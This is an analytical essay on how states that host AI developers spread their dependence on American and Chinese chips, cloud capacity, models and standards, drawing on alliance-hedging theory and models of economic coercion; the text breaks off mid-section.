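# How countries that host AI developers divide their dependence between American and Chinese suppliers, standards and institutions

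## What AI developers depend on and who supplies it

A company that trains advanced AI models needs chips, computing capacity, electricity, other people's published research and models, and rules that let it sell the result. Hardly any country supplies all of these for itself, and the two largest suppliers, the United States and China, are rivals. Mistral, the French developer that the European Union treats as its champion, is affected by both. It uses processors from Nvidia, the American chip designer, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes its growing reliance on Microsoft for financing and customers. Its customers can also download Chinese models that come close to the best American ones and cost almost nothing, which weakens the case for paying to train another. Europe's AI Act sets Mistral's legal duties as a maker of general-purpose models. Mistral cannot easily spend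 enough to change its position. *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group study, puts its revenue, valuation and capital raised each at roughly 2 percent of OpenAI's.

France is a host jurisdiction, meaning a state, or the European Union, where a developer of general-purpose models has its seat or whose law binds that developer. It is also a middle power, a state with real technical or economic weight that cannot match the United States or China across everything AI needs. Analysts divide these needs into layers, which together they call the stack. The layers that matter here are minerals and energy, chipmaking tools, chips, cloud computing, models, applications, technical standards, and the means of verification.

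Rhodium Group, an American research firm, published the broadest attempt to score the AI stack, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, in August 2026. The report converts market shares for individual products into scores from 0 to 4 and averages them into scores for eight layers, including telecoms networks and connected devices. It compares China with a bloc it calls the G7+, which consists of the G7, the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. China dominates raw materials and devices and leads in energy. The bloc dominates chips, cloud computing and applications and has a slight edge in networks, and the two are about equal in models.

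Those scores treat the bloc as one supplier. That suits a strategy aimed at China, but a government in Seoul or Paris can learn little from it about whom it depends on, since much of that dependence is on the United States. Averaging also hides chokepoints, which are supplies that a few firms or states control and others cannot quickly replace, so a layer can score well even if it depends on one factory.

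### From minerals to chips

China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals that Rhodium Group counts as strategic. Even small quantities of a mineral can be important. Germanium, for example, goes into the cores of the fibre-optic cables that link the machines in a data centre, and China produces about 79 percent of it. The International Energy Agency puts the average lead time for a rare-earth mine outside China at about eight years. Replacing the whole supply chain would probably take longer, because new refineries elsewhere would also have to find buyers, and China accounts for over half of world demand for several of these minerals.

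Data centres draw electricity from the local grid, so cross-border trade is mostly in fuel, turbines and transformers. Cheap power makes up for some of the weakness in Chinese chips. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than double the projected figure for the United States. But Huawei's flagship AI system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so with Huawei hardware that power would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware.

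That weakness starts with the machines, design software and chemicals for advanced chips, which come almost entirely from the G7+ countries, from firms such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Foreign toolmakers still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market, but sales in China by the five largest foreign firms have shrunk by about 3 percent a year since mid-2024, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36 percent a year. Nobody has a firm date for when China could fully replace foreign tools. Rhodium Group's pessimistic scenario, which it offers as a thought experiment rather than a forecast, has China matching the most advanced lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, by 2035.

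A few companies supply most AI chips and the memory they need. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate is based on revenue, company filings and analysts' reports, so the proportions are more reliable than the exact numbers. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it, and its American expansion began operating only in 2025. Each of those chips also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory packaged beside the processor. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85 percent of that market by Rhodium Group's figures, or roughly 80 percent by those of Lang and colleagues, and the American firm Micron has most or all of the rest.

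China is the only country trying to replace this entire layer. Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC make their best chips on a 7-nanometre process (the smaller the number, the newer the process). TSMC's capacity on newer processes is more than 11 times their 7-nanometre capacity, and TSMC is already moving most of its advanced production to 2 nanometres and below. Rhodium Group expects China to make enough processor dies in 2027 for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million Huawei AI chips, depending on how many dies are usable and how much capacity goes to them. Nvidia had already shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to late 2025. The dies also cannot be used without the memory, which the United States now bars from sale to China through export controls, laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to foreign users. The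 Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to mass-produce its own version in 2026, a goal that Rhodium Group called unproven in August.

### Computing power

Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so who owns the hardware matters as much as where it is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A data center in Frankfurt may therefore belong to an American company and be subject to American law. Epoch AI's estimate is based on records of who acquired chips from five large makers, and it misses some owners.

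How far the United States leads China depends heavily on what one counts.

| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2025 | over 50 GW | 31 GW | 1.6 | Lang and colleagues |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% of world total | 15% of world total | 5 | Epoch AI |
| AI chips in place, converted to a standard Nvidia chip | not given | not given | 8 | Exponential View, cited by Lang and colleagues |
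| Spending on data centres by AI firms, 2025 | not given | not given | 10 | Rhodium Group |
| Number of data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 12 | Stanford HAI |

The first and last rows are poor measures of AI capacity. Counting buildings ignores their size and puts Germany and Britain ahead of China. Counting gigawatts includes ordinary servers; Lang and colleagues used it as a stand-in because they found no comparable national figures for AI capacity alone. The fivefold and eightfold estimates do measure AI capacity. The common claim that the United States and China hold 90 percent of AI computing power comes from the Epoch AI row, which is a year and a half old. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has since added a database that locates chips using customs records and domestic production, so it relies less on knowing about each cluster.

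Investment is similarly uneven. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Brookings points out that this count leaves out much Chinese funding because it comes through the state. The gap is smaller in capital spending by the largest technology companies, which is over $400 billion for American companies and $63 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio nearer 6. No middle power comes close on either measure, and Rhodium Group expects Chinese cloud companies to have little capacity to compete abroad before 2030. A country that wants large-scale AI computing this decade will mostly run it on American designs.

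### Models and applications

Countries' model output is usually measured by the number of "notable" models they produce in a year. Epoch AI keeps the list by hand and includes models that set a record on a recognised test or are highly cited, widely used or historically important. A model belongs to a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. Rhodium Group, using the list as it stood in January 2026, found 45 American and 31 Chinese models for 2025. Stanford HAI, using a snapshot from a month later, counted 50 and 30, with five for South Korea and one each for France, Britain and Canada. Stanford HAI later revised its web edition, which has 59 and 35, and the South Korean science ministry now counts eight Korean models.

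The American lead of about three to two holds up despite all this, but the ranking of middle powers barely does, if at all, because a single decision by the list's curators can double a country's total when that total is one.

American and Chinese models are closer in quality than in quantity. Stanford HAI put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Rhodium Group, using an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests, found that Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months since 2023. Both findings can be true, because gaining a few points on a ranking may take months.

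Chinese developers gain their reach at this layer by giving models away. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it, though the licence may forbid commercial use or set conditions. Chinese developers accounted for 41 percent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and American developers for 31 percent. Low prices also help Chinese developers when a company pays for hosting. In May 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, then China's strongest model, cost $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill), against $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Models are the quickest layer to replace, and many companies already run several side by side, but only a few countries have the means to train a rival to the best ones.

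In applications, the balance shifts back towards the United States. It has 37 of the companies earning over $1 billion a year from online business software, while China has none. The two are nearly level in consumer AI apps, where the leading American products had about 1.4 billion monthly users in June 2026 and the leading Chinese products had about 1.3 billion. Buyers of business software can become dependent on an AI model they did not choose, because the software company decides which model its product uses.

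### Buying, depending and being open to pressure

None of these shares alone shows how exposed a country is. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, sends its engineers' routine AI work to Chinese open-weight models by default and keeps frontier models for planning. In effect, it buys from both American and Chinese suppliers, and because it could move the work again next month, these purchases create little dependence on either.

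A developer depends on a supplier when replacing it would cost a great deal or take a long time. Noetra, a Japanese venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is building models for robots and factories and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Most production AI code written for Nvidia's software would need rewriting to run on Huawei's, according to Lang and colleagues, and Huawei could not readily supply the chips. Noetra therefore depends on Nvidia, whereas Coinbase does not depend on any supplier in this way.

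A country is open to pressure only if someone on the supplying side, usually a government, is also able and willing to stop the supply. The United States can do this to Japan through export controls, which cover even some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. How quickly a cutoff takes effect depends on the layer. Installed chips keep working after a licence lapses, though the next order may never arrive. A model that runs on its developer's servers can become unavailable within a day, as two of Anthropic's did worldwide in June 2026 after an American export-control directive. A downloaded open-weight model cannot be recalled, but its developer can keep the next version private or tighten the licence, and some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate terms.

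American chip designers need South Korean memory at least as much as South Korea needs American processors, but this dependence creates little pressure, and Seoul has strong reasons not to use it as leverage. Brookings, which wants middle powers to keep dependence from turning into subordination, advises against using such positions as weapons. A supplier's power also depends on more than its market share.

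### Standards and verification

A standard is a shared specification that products must meet to work together or to be sold, so a country's choice of standard affects whose products will work there. For example, China has set aside the upper part of the 6 GHz radio band for mobile networks, while the United States gave the whole band to Wi-Fi. During 2025 Brazil, India and several EU members signalled that they would follow China, and Rhodium Group expects the choice to favour Chinese equipment makers, which are already designing for it. A government could reverse the decision quickly, but replacing the masts, handsets and factory robots that companies had bought because of it would take longer.

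Rules for AI products work in much the same way, and Europe is one of the suppliers. American and Japanese developers must meet European requirements to serve European customers, and whoever writes the detailed specifications determines how much work that takes.

Verification means checking, by test, inspection or technical means, that a chip, model or developer is what it is said to be and does what was promised. A state that cannot do this itself relies on others that can. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the British and American governments' testing institutes jointly assessed its hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that in a simulated company network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished once in ten attempts. Few of the ministries that could read this result could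 have produced it. The testers also made reasonable choices that a country without a laboratory has to accept, switching off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability and basing K3's overall score on a single set of 41 tasks.

Closed models are even harder to check, because outsiders see only what the developer allows. Even national prestige depends on measurements made by others. The Korean ministry, for example, cites Epoch AI's list to show how well Korea is doing.

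### Sovereign AI

Governments have responded to this dependence with programmes they call sovereign AI. The phrase covers anything from full self-supply to a preference for local firms in public purchasing, so a study's findings depend on its definition. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) defines sovereign AI as autonomous control of every layer and concludes that virtually no state can have it. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), instead counts projects that have a documented government commitment, a stated national interest, and real public support for computing infrastructure, models or data. Where budgets are public, it requires at least $2 million for infrastructure projects and $250,000 for the others. It excludes the United States and China.

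The first release, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by Pablo Chavez, one of the compilers. By mid-year the list had grown to 184. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that more than three fifths of the projects name a foreign partner and that four fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects openly rely on an American firm. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Most national data centres that governments build to avoid relying on American cloud companies still use American chips.

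The share of projects naming no foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after April. This may reflect a move towards independence, or governments may only be disclosing less, since the index relies on what they disclose. The models themselves are better evidence of a move towards independence. About 40 percent of national model projects now train from scratch, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), though two thirds of those have under 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Small models can still be good enough. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and it translated them better than a model from Meta.

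### Which states, and why the largest two are among them

The states whose choices matter most here have AI developers, large markets or a chokepoint of their own: the European Union (including France, Germany and the Netherlands), Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Some smaller states are included because they deal with both camps. Kazakhstan, for example, has joined both the American-led grouping on AI supply chains and the Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. A list of suppliers alone cannot show whether such states are hedging, that is, keeping a fallback with each rival.

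The United States and China also depend on foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice these two, and dependent states, which are all the others. This division fits frontier models but not most other layers of the AI stack. American AI companies need Taiwanese factories, Korean memory, Dutch and Japanese tools, and Chinese minerals. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to supplying most of the stack alone, but China still needs foreign tools to make its chips. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that the gap with the United States lay mainly in computing power. The United States is weaker further down the stack. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated that building Tesla's Optimus robot without Chinese components would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000.

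## How states act between rival powers: the theory before AI

Political scientists studied how weaker states behave between rival great powers long before governments worried about AI chips. They had in mind military dependence, in which weaker states needed troops, bases and promises of protection. Commentators now apply terms from this research to technology, often loosely.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

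A state balances when it builds up its own strength or joins others against a power it sees as a threat. It bandwagons when it sides with the stronger or more threatening power, for safety or gain. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states generally balance. Snyder reached the same conclusion from game theory in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). A state that can make the weaker coalition the stronger one by joining it can demand a large share of the gains, while a state that joins the side already ahead adds less and has less to bargain with.

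Stephen Walt revised this account in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that governments respond to threats and not to power alone. *Hedging as Risk Management* (Haacke and Ciorciari, 2022) lists the four components of threat in Walt's theory: a state's total power, its proximity, its ability to attack and its aggressive intentions. A government might therefore ally with the world's most powerful state against a weaker neighbor.

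This tradition treats bandwagoning as a last resort. *Choosing not to choose* (Figiaconi, 2025) quotes a standard definition in which a threatened state gives up on stopping an aggressor and joins it for a small part of the spoils. Randall Schweller argued in 1994 that states also bandwagon for profit. A state that joined because it was threatened should change sides once someone else can protect it, whereas one that joined for profit should leave when the profits end.

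Schweller later argued that some governments recognise a threat but do too little about it, because their countries are divided and their leaders will not take the political risk of resisting. He called this underbalancing. A government's inaction is therefore poor evidence that it feels safe or has a clever plan.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies fear both abandonment, in which a partner deserts them, and entrapment, in which a partner drags them into its own quarrels. Snyder, who credits Michael Mandelbaum with introducing both terms in 1981, explained why a government that eases one fear usually makes the other worse.

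A government that fears its ally will desert it can promise firmer support. But the ally may then take a harder line in its own disputes, which makes the government more likely to have to fight over something it cares little about. The promise also closes off other possible partners, so the government loses bargaining power. A government that fears this kind of entrapment can hold back support or threaten not to help. That may restrain the ally, but it also gives the ally a reason to look for a more reliable partner.

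A rival makes alliances harder to manage. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, realised that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were making Germany feel encircled. He could do little about it, because conciliating Germany might have cost him both partners. A government in his position has to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it. Mixed and ambiguous messages may achieve this, but they can also go badly wrong. Grey's clear warning that Britain would not stay neutral reached Germany too late to affect its decisions.

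The ally that needs the other more makes the concessions. Before 1914 France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so France strengthened the alliance by increasing its own commitment. Britain, however, needed France more than France needed it, so France was able to extract a firmer British commitment.

Snyder thought that these fears were strongest among several powers of similar weight, as in 1914, and much weaker when two superpowers dominate. The United States had its own reasons to keep the Soviet Union out of Western Europe, so European governments could quarrel with Washington without much risk that it would abandon them. Snyder limited this argument to Europe, and it depends on the superpower continuing to oppose its rival. According to Chan (2026), officials in Tokyo reportedly worried before the 2026 Trump–Xi summit that Washington might make concessions over Taiwan. Allies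 can evidently still fear abandonment in a contest between two powers if their protector might strike a deal with its rival.

### Hedging in Southeast Asia

By the late 1990s most Southeast Asian governments wanted good relations with both China and the United States and would not ally fully with either. Neither balancing nor bandwagoning described this well, so scholars borrowed the term "hedging" from finance, where an investor hedges by taking a position that will offset losses on another.

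Evelyn Goh's 2005 work on hedging was among the first and most influential. She described hedging as cultivating a middle position to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. Haacke, in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, sets out the three parts Goh found in practice: governments engaged China, drew all the major powers into regional institutions, and balanced indirectly by helping the United States keep its forces in the region. Goh's middle position was not an equal distance from both powers, since it aimed partly to preserve American dominance.

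Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian scholar, has produced the most detailed version. Kuik, in *Light or Heavy Hedging*, written with a co-author, Rozman, requires three things of a hedger:

1. It does not take sides between the competing powers.
2. It adopts opposite measures that counteract each other.
3. It uses those measures to preserve its gains and to keep a fallback.

A state that meets only one of these conditions is doing something else. A non-aligned state, for example, may avoid taking sides but adopt no offsetting measures.

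Hedging combines two opposite groups of measures. One is meant to make the most of good relations with a big power through trade, shared institutions, and selective deference on issues that matter to it. The other limits the damage if relations sour. A government can spread its trade among more partners, encourage other powers to stay involved in the region, and strengthen its armed forces without naming an enemy. Heavy hedgers put more effort into this second group than light hedgers do. Kuik attributes the difference mostly to domestic politics, arguing that ruling parties choose the mix that helps them justify their rule.

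Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argue in *Reassessing Hedging* that broad definitions of hedging include far too much. They exclude any activity that involves no trade-off in a government's security choices, which rules out most trade and diplomacy. They count only signalling that leaves the great powers unsure how far a state shares their security interests. A state that hedges in this way keeps its autonomy but gives up some of the protection that a clear alignment would bring. Many Asian states cannot hedge in this sense because they already have a treaty alliance with the United States or a serious territorial dispute with China. In Southeast Asia, Lim and Cooper counted only four hedgers: Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei.

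### One state, several verdicts

Scholars ought to agree about Singapore. China is its largest trading partner, and the two upgraded their free trade agreement in 2018. Its leaders repeatedly say they do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing. Singapore has also built facilities for American aircraft carriers at its Changi naval base, has hosted American P-8 surveillance aircraft since December 2015, and sends more than 1,000 military personnel a year to train or serve in the United States.

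Goh counted Singapore as a hedger that leaned towards the United States. Lim and Cooper also classed it as a hedger, because it sends both friendly and critical signals to each power. Haacke, however, concluded that it was balancing against China. He noted that the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, said in 2016 that international law and open sea lanes were matters of survival, that the navy was buying submarines able to patrol distant sea lanes, and that Singapore had far less military cooperation with China than with the United States. Scholars also disagree about Malaysia.

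| Scholar | What makes a state a hedger | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh (2005) | Engages China while helping to keep the United States in the region | Hedging, closer to the United States | Hedging, in the middle |
| Kuik | Takes opposite measures without taking sides | Hedging, heavily | Hedging, lightly |
| Lim and Cooper | Sends ambiguous signals about security alignment | Hedging | Not hedging; an emerging American partner |
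| Haacke | Manages a risk, and leaves its future alignment unclear | Balancing against China | Hedging |

Some of the differences arise because the scholars wrote at different times, and China became more assertive in the 2010s. But Lim and Cooper wrote within about four years of Haacke and still disagree with him about both states.

### Does the word cover everything?

John Ciorciari objected that hedging, broadly defined, is "ubiquitous in the contemporary order". Nearly every government trades with rivals and also takes some precautions against them. Jones and Jenne (2021), in *Hedging and grand strategy in Southeast Asian foreign policy*, go further. They consider the concept a residual category for whatever is neither balancing nor bandwagoning, and argue that it overstates how strategic governments are. A small state may simply be adjusting to events.

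Haacke and Ciorciari reply by defining hedging more narrowly, as a way of managing risks rather than threats. A threat comes from a state that appears to intend harm and to be able to inflict it now, while a risk is a possible future harm, which a government weighs by its likelihood and severity. In their account, states balance or bandwagon in response to threats and hedge in response to risks, and seeking profit is not part of hedging. They also reject the idea that hedging is only prudent diplomacy, since almost any sensible act of foreign policy would then count as hedging.

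This narrows the concept, but observers then have to work out what leaders believe, because Haacke and Ciorciari accept that risk and threat lie on a spectrum and that governments judge them subjectively. Haacke warns that small states will often avoid calling a great power a threat in public. Singapore counts as a balancer in his study partly because its prime minister spoke so bluntly. With the same navy but a quieter prime minister, it might have looked more like a hedger.

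Gonzalez-Pujol (2024), in *Theorising the Hedging Strategy*, answers Ciorciari differently. He points out that most great powers of the twentieth century seemed to practise balancing, yet nobody discarded that word. He is right that a behaviour can be common and still distinct. The concept is useless only if no conduct would count as a failure to hedge. He also argues that a definition limited to security misses much of foreign policy. In the case of AI, a strictly military definition would leave out most purchases of chips and models.

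Kuik's three tests therefore suit AI supply best, provided that one adds Lim and Cooper's requirement that the state give something up. A government hedges when it pays for a fallback that it would not otherwise need, or accepts one supplier's displeasure to keep the other available. Its companies' use of both American and Chinese models does not by itself amount to hedging.

### When hedging is possible

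Hedging is easiest when rivalry is moderate and nobody knows who will win, because a government that knew the outcome would have little reason to insure against the alternative. *When Hedging Fails* (Korolev, 2025) adds that a hedging state needs a source of protection and leaders who judge its position prudently. Korolev compares Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych, where hedging failed, with Malaysia and Vietnam, where it has largely worked. The Philippines is a partial success in his account, because it gave up some autonomy for closer security ties. As great-power rivalry intensifies, states need more protection and their mistakes do more harm. Of his three factors, prudence has the weakest evidence, since leaders whose hedging has failed nearly always look imprudent afterwards.

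Hedging also depends on the great powers tolerating it. Korolev cites a December 2012 report that the EU considered any Ukrainian role in Russia's customs union incompatible with closer integration with Europe. A state that can trade with two blocs still cannot belong to both if one of them forbids it. Such prohibitions can arise even in a mild rivalry, so the intensity of a rivalry only partly indicates how much room a state has to hedge.

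Scholars disagree about whether the room for hedging is shrinking. *After Hedging* (2023), by He and Feng, finds the strategy increasingly hard to maintain as the rivalry between the United States and China intensifies. In *Hedging in Post-Pandemic Asia*, an Asan Forum essay, Kuik expects growing uncertainty to make hedging more common short of open war, which would leave small states no room to hedge. Both views can be true if governments want to hedge more but find it harder to do so.

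Chan raises a different problem with hedging, which assumes that the two powers oppose each other, so that one can offset the other. If both put pressure on smaller states, or settle matters between themselves, neither is a good fallback. Chan argues that much recent diplomacy among middle powers, such as the trade agreement that the EU and India concluded in January 2026, is better understood as an effort to depend less on both.

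### Why great powers may put up with hedgers

Simón and Figiaconi (2024) argue in *Better safe than sorry* that great powers avoid pressing "high-value" hedgers, states whose location or capabilities could tip the outcome of a war, to choose a side. Each power would like such a state as an ally, but pressure might drive it to the other side, which would be worse than its neutrality. Both powers therefore settle for keeping it neutral. The established power shows that it remains committed to the region, for example through arms sales and military visits, while the rising power uses restraint and economic offers to show that it means no harm.

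Their historical case is the Netherlands before and during the First World War. Germany wanted a neutral neighbour to cover the right flank of its advance on France and to let in food and raw materials despite a British blockade. Britain feared that if the Dutch abandoned neutrality, Germany would overrun them and use their ports. The Dutch took neutrality so seriously that when the chief of their general staff asked which country he should prepare to fight, the government would not tell him. Both powers treated the Dutch harshly at times. Germany, for example, laid mines in a disputed estuary in 1914 and later coerced the Dutch into letting military trains through.

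Singapore is the modern case of hedging. Simón and Figiaconi define a hedger as a state with no security ties to either power, or with similar ties to both. Singapore is an odd example by that definition, because their own evidence includes $8.5 billion of active American arms sales in 2021 and regular visits by American warships, compared with some joint exercises with China. China also departed from restraint when it held nine Singaporean armoured vehicles in Hong Kong for two months from November 2016.

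Belgium is a harder case for the argument. It was also neutral and bordered the Netherlands, but Germany invaded it in August 1914 to reach France. A valuable location protected the Dutch because both sides could use their neutrality. Simón and Figiaconi leave open whether the same holds for technology, and there is reason to doubt it. A Dutch toolmaker that sells to everyone is useful to China, but the United States gains most if the firm refuses to sell to China. Washington therefore has less reason to accept neutrality in chipmaking tools than Britain had to accept Dutch neutrality in 1914.

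### Five predictions about AI suppliers

Applying these ideas to AI means treating the supplier of chips or models as a kind of protector. Abandonment then means the supplier withholds its products, and entrapment means a government has to join the supplier's restrictions on its rival and then loses sales or suffers retaliation. The comparison is imperfect because companies do most of the buying and may care only about price. Suppliers can also exploit their position in a network directly, which political scientists call weaponised interdependence. If alliance theories still apply, the record since 2018 should match the following predictions.

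1. When a supplier restricts one customer, governments that depend on the same supplier and cannot replace it will offer it more, such as investment or help with export controls. Governments that have an alternative will put money into that instead. The prediction fails if the most dependent governments loosen their ties, or if nobody reacts.

2. A government that commits itself firmly to one supplier will get worse terms afterwards than a similar government that keeps its options open. This follows from Snyder's reasoning about bargaining power. Schweller's idea of bandwagoning for profit points the other way, towards larger chip allocations and easier licences for those that join early.

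3. Governments that see China as a military threat will pay to remove Chinese suppliers even where the Chinese product is cheaper and has no obvious military use. Governments without that fear will not do so unless someone makes them. If Japan keeps Chinese equipment and models as readily as the Gulf states do, the prediction is wrong.

4. Hedging will end one layer at a time. Governments will keep both suppliers wherever neither demands exclusivity, and choose between them where one makes that demand and can check that they comply. States that pick sides without any such demand, or openly use both suppliers in defiance of it, would count against this.

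5. Washington and Beijing will both treat states that control a chokepoint, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, more gently than comparable states without one. The prediction fails if those three face the earliest and heaviest demands.

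## When dependence gives a supplier power: the economics

Economists study how much a supplier can demand by threatening to stop selling, whereas alliance theorists study whether it will stay loyal. Albert Hirschman began this line of economic work in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), prompted by Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours before the war. He advised small countries not to let one great trading country take too large a share of their trade, and he devised an index to measure how concentrated that trade was. Competition authorities now use a version of it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure concentration in industries.

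### Cutting users off and watching them

Many networks become concentrated around a few hubs, because new users gain most by connecting where others already are. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that this gives power to any state that has both legal authority over the busiest hubs and domestic institutions able to use that authority. Such a state can deny its adversaries access, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate.

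SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is a well-known case of dependence giving governments power. The United States obtained transaction records from SWIFT to trace terrorist financing, and SWIFT later disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can read customers' requests and withdraw the service, but it can do neither with an open-weight model that customers have downloaded.

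Farrell and Newman also warn that a state can overuse these tools. Governments that fear becoming targets may leave the network or build another one. Russia built its own bank messaging system after the 2014 sanctions, and China has been expanding one too. Neither yet matches SWIFT, and a bank that left SWIFT would lose its connection to everyone who stayed. Resentment alone may therefore not drive users away, because how many leave depends on what they would lose.

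### What a threat can extract

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, put that cost at the centre of a formal model. They call the coercing state the hegemon. The model has three steps:

1. Every government sets taxes and subsidies that steer what its own firms buy.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm must pay a sum of money or change its purchases, or it loses every input the hegemon controls.
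3. Firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

A firm accepts only if it does at least as well as it would by refusing:

$$V_i(\tau_m) - T_i \ge V_i^{o}$$

Here $V_i(\tau_m)$ is what firm *i* earns with access to the hegemon's inputs after making the changes $\tau_m$ that the hegemon demands, $T_i$ is the payment, and $V_i^{o}$, its outside option, is what it earns without access. The hegemon's power is the difference between the firm's earnings with and without access before the hegemon demands anything.

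Suppose a firm earns 100 with American chips and 60 without them. Washington can extract up to 40, in money or in concessions such as dropping a Chinese supplier. Now suppose the firm's government had earlier subsidised a domestic alternative. The firm earns 80 without American chips but only 90 with them, because it has spread its work over two systems. Washington can now extract only 10. Total earnings have fallen from 100 to 90, but the firm keeps at least 80 instead of 60. Leaving aside its cost, the subsidy was therefore worthwhile even though the domestic product is worse.

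Clayton and colleagues call such measures anti-coercion policy. The hegemon, by contrast, gains by making its own product more attractive, for example by selling it cheaply, and by persuading foreign firms to use less of any alternative.

The assumption that the hegemon captures the whole gap is strong, because real customers bargain and smuggle. An extension in an earlier version of the paper (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) lets the firm keep part of the gap, and the conflict of interest remains.

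A threat to cut off supply is weak when the target can find a close substitute. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025) notes that withholding ASML's chipmaking machines from China has force only as long as China cannot buy or build something similar. The paper also distinguishes threats from promised benefits. A promise makes agreeing more valuable without making refusal worse, so it gives firms less reason to prepare for a break with the supplier. A government that offers chips as a reward should therefore provoke less diversification than one that threatens to take them away, though this result is theoretical and the paper does not test it.

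Washington can also choose whom to threaten. To keep advanced lithography tools out of China, it could press ASML or the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines this choice using Huawei equipment, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. A firm deciding whether to give up the equipment considers its own loss but not the loss to the remaining users, and Washington can exploit this by pressing firms one at a time. A government would consider the combined loss and resist harder, but it can also restrain firms that Washington has no direct way to threaten. If the firms that need American inputs are not the ones using Huawei equipment, Washington can threaten the firms that need the inputs to make the government restrain the Huawei users. The model assumes that the government does nothing in advance to protect its firms,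 which poorly describes governments since 2018.

### Why separate protection can leave everyone worse off

If governments protect their firms separately, they may together destroy much of the benefit of trade. This could happen because a payment system, or a programming platform for chips, becomes more useful as more people adopt it. When one country moves its firms to a domestic alternative, the shared system becomes slightly less useful to the remaining users, who then have more reason to leave as well. The 2024 version calls this a "fragmentation doom loop".

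In the simplest form of the model, every country bans the hegemon's service. The hegemon would take all the gains from using the service, so a country loses nothing by staying out, and its home alternative improves when everyone at home uses it. All countries, including the hegemon, are worse off than if no country could coerce others and each set its own policies. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and in their general version governments only tend to move away from the hegemon's inputs.

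The hegemon can avoid some of this if it can commit to taking only a small fixed fraction of the value of access. Other countries would then keep using its service, and both sides would gain. By this logic, a binding American promise not to cut off chip supplies could increase American power, because customers would stop paying for alternatives. But such a promise is hard to make binding. Clayton and colleagues suggest that weaker commitment to international rules in both Beijing and Washington helps explain the recent rise in economic threats, but they do not test this.

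The economic model fits some parts of AI better than others. Nvidia's software becomes more valuable as more programmers write for it, much as a payment system does as more people use it. For AI models, the scale effect comes from the large fixed cost of training. If ten governments each train a similar model, they pay that cost ten times.

Fragmentation may also affect the risk of war. In the model in *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025), the chance that two rivals settle a dispute depends on how much they would lose from a war, which depends on how much they trade. Reducing trade for security could therefore weaken one reason to keep the peace.

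### Measuring power

Clayton and colleagues define the power of hegemon *m* over country *n* as the proportional loss of profits when the country's producers lose everything the hegemon controls:

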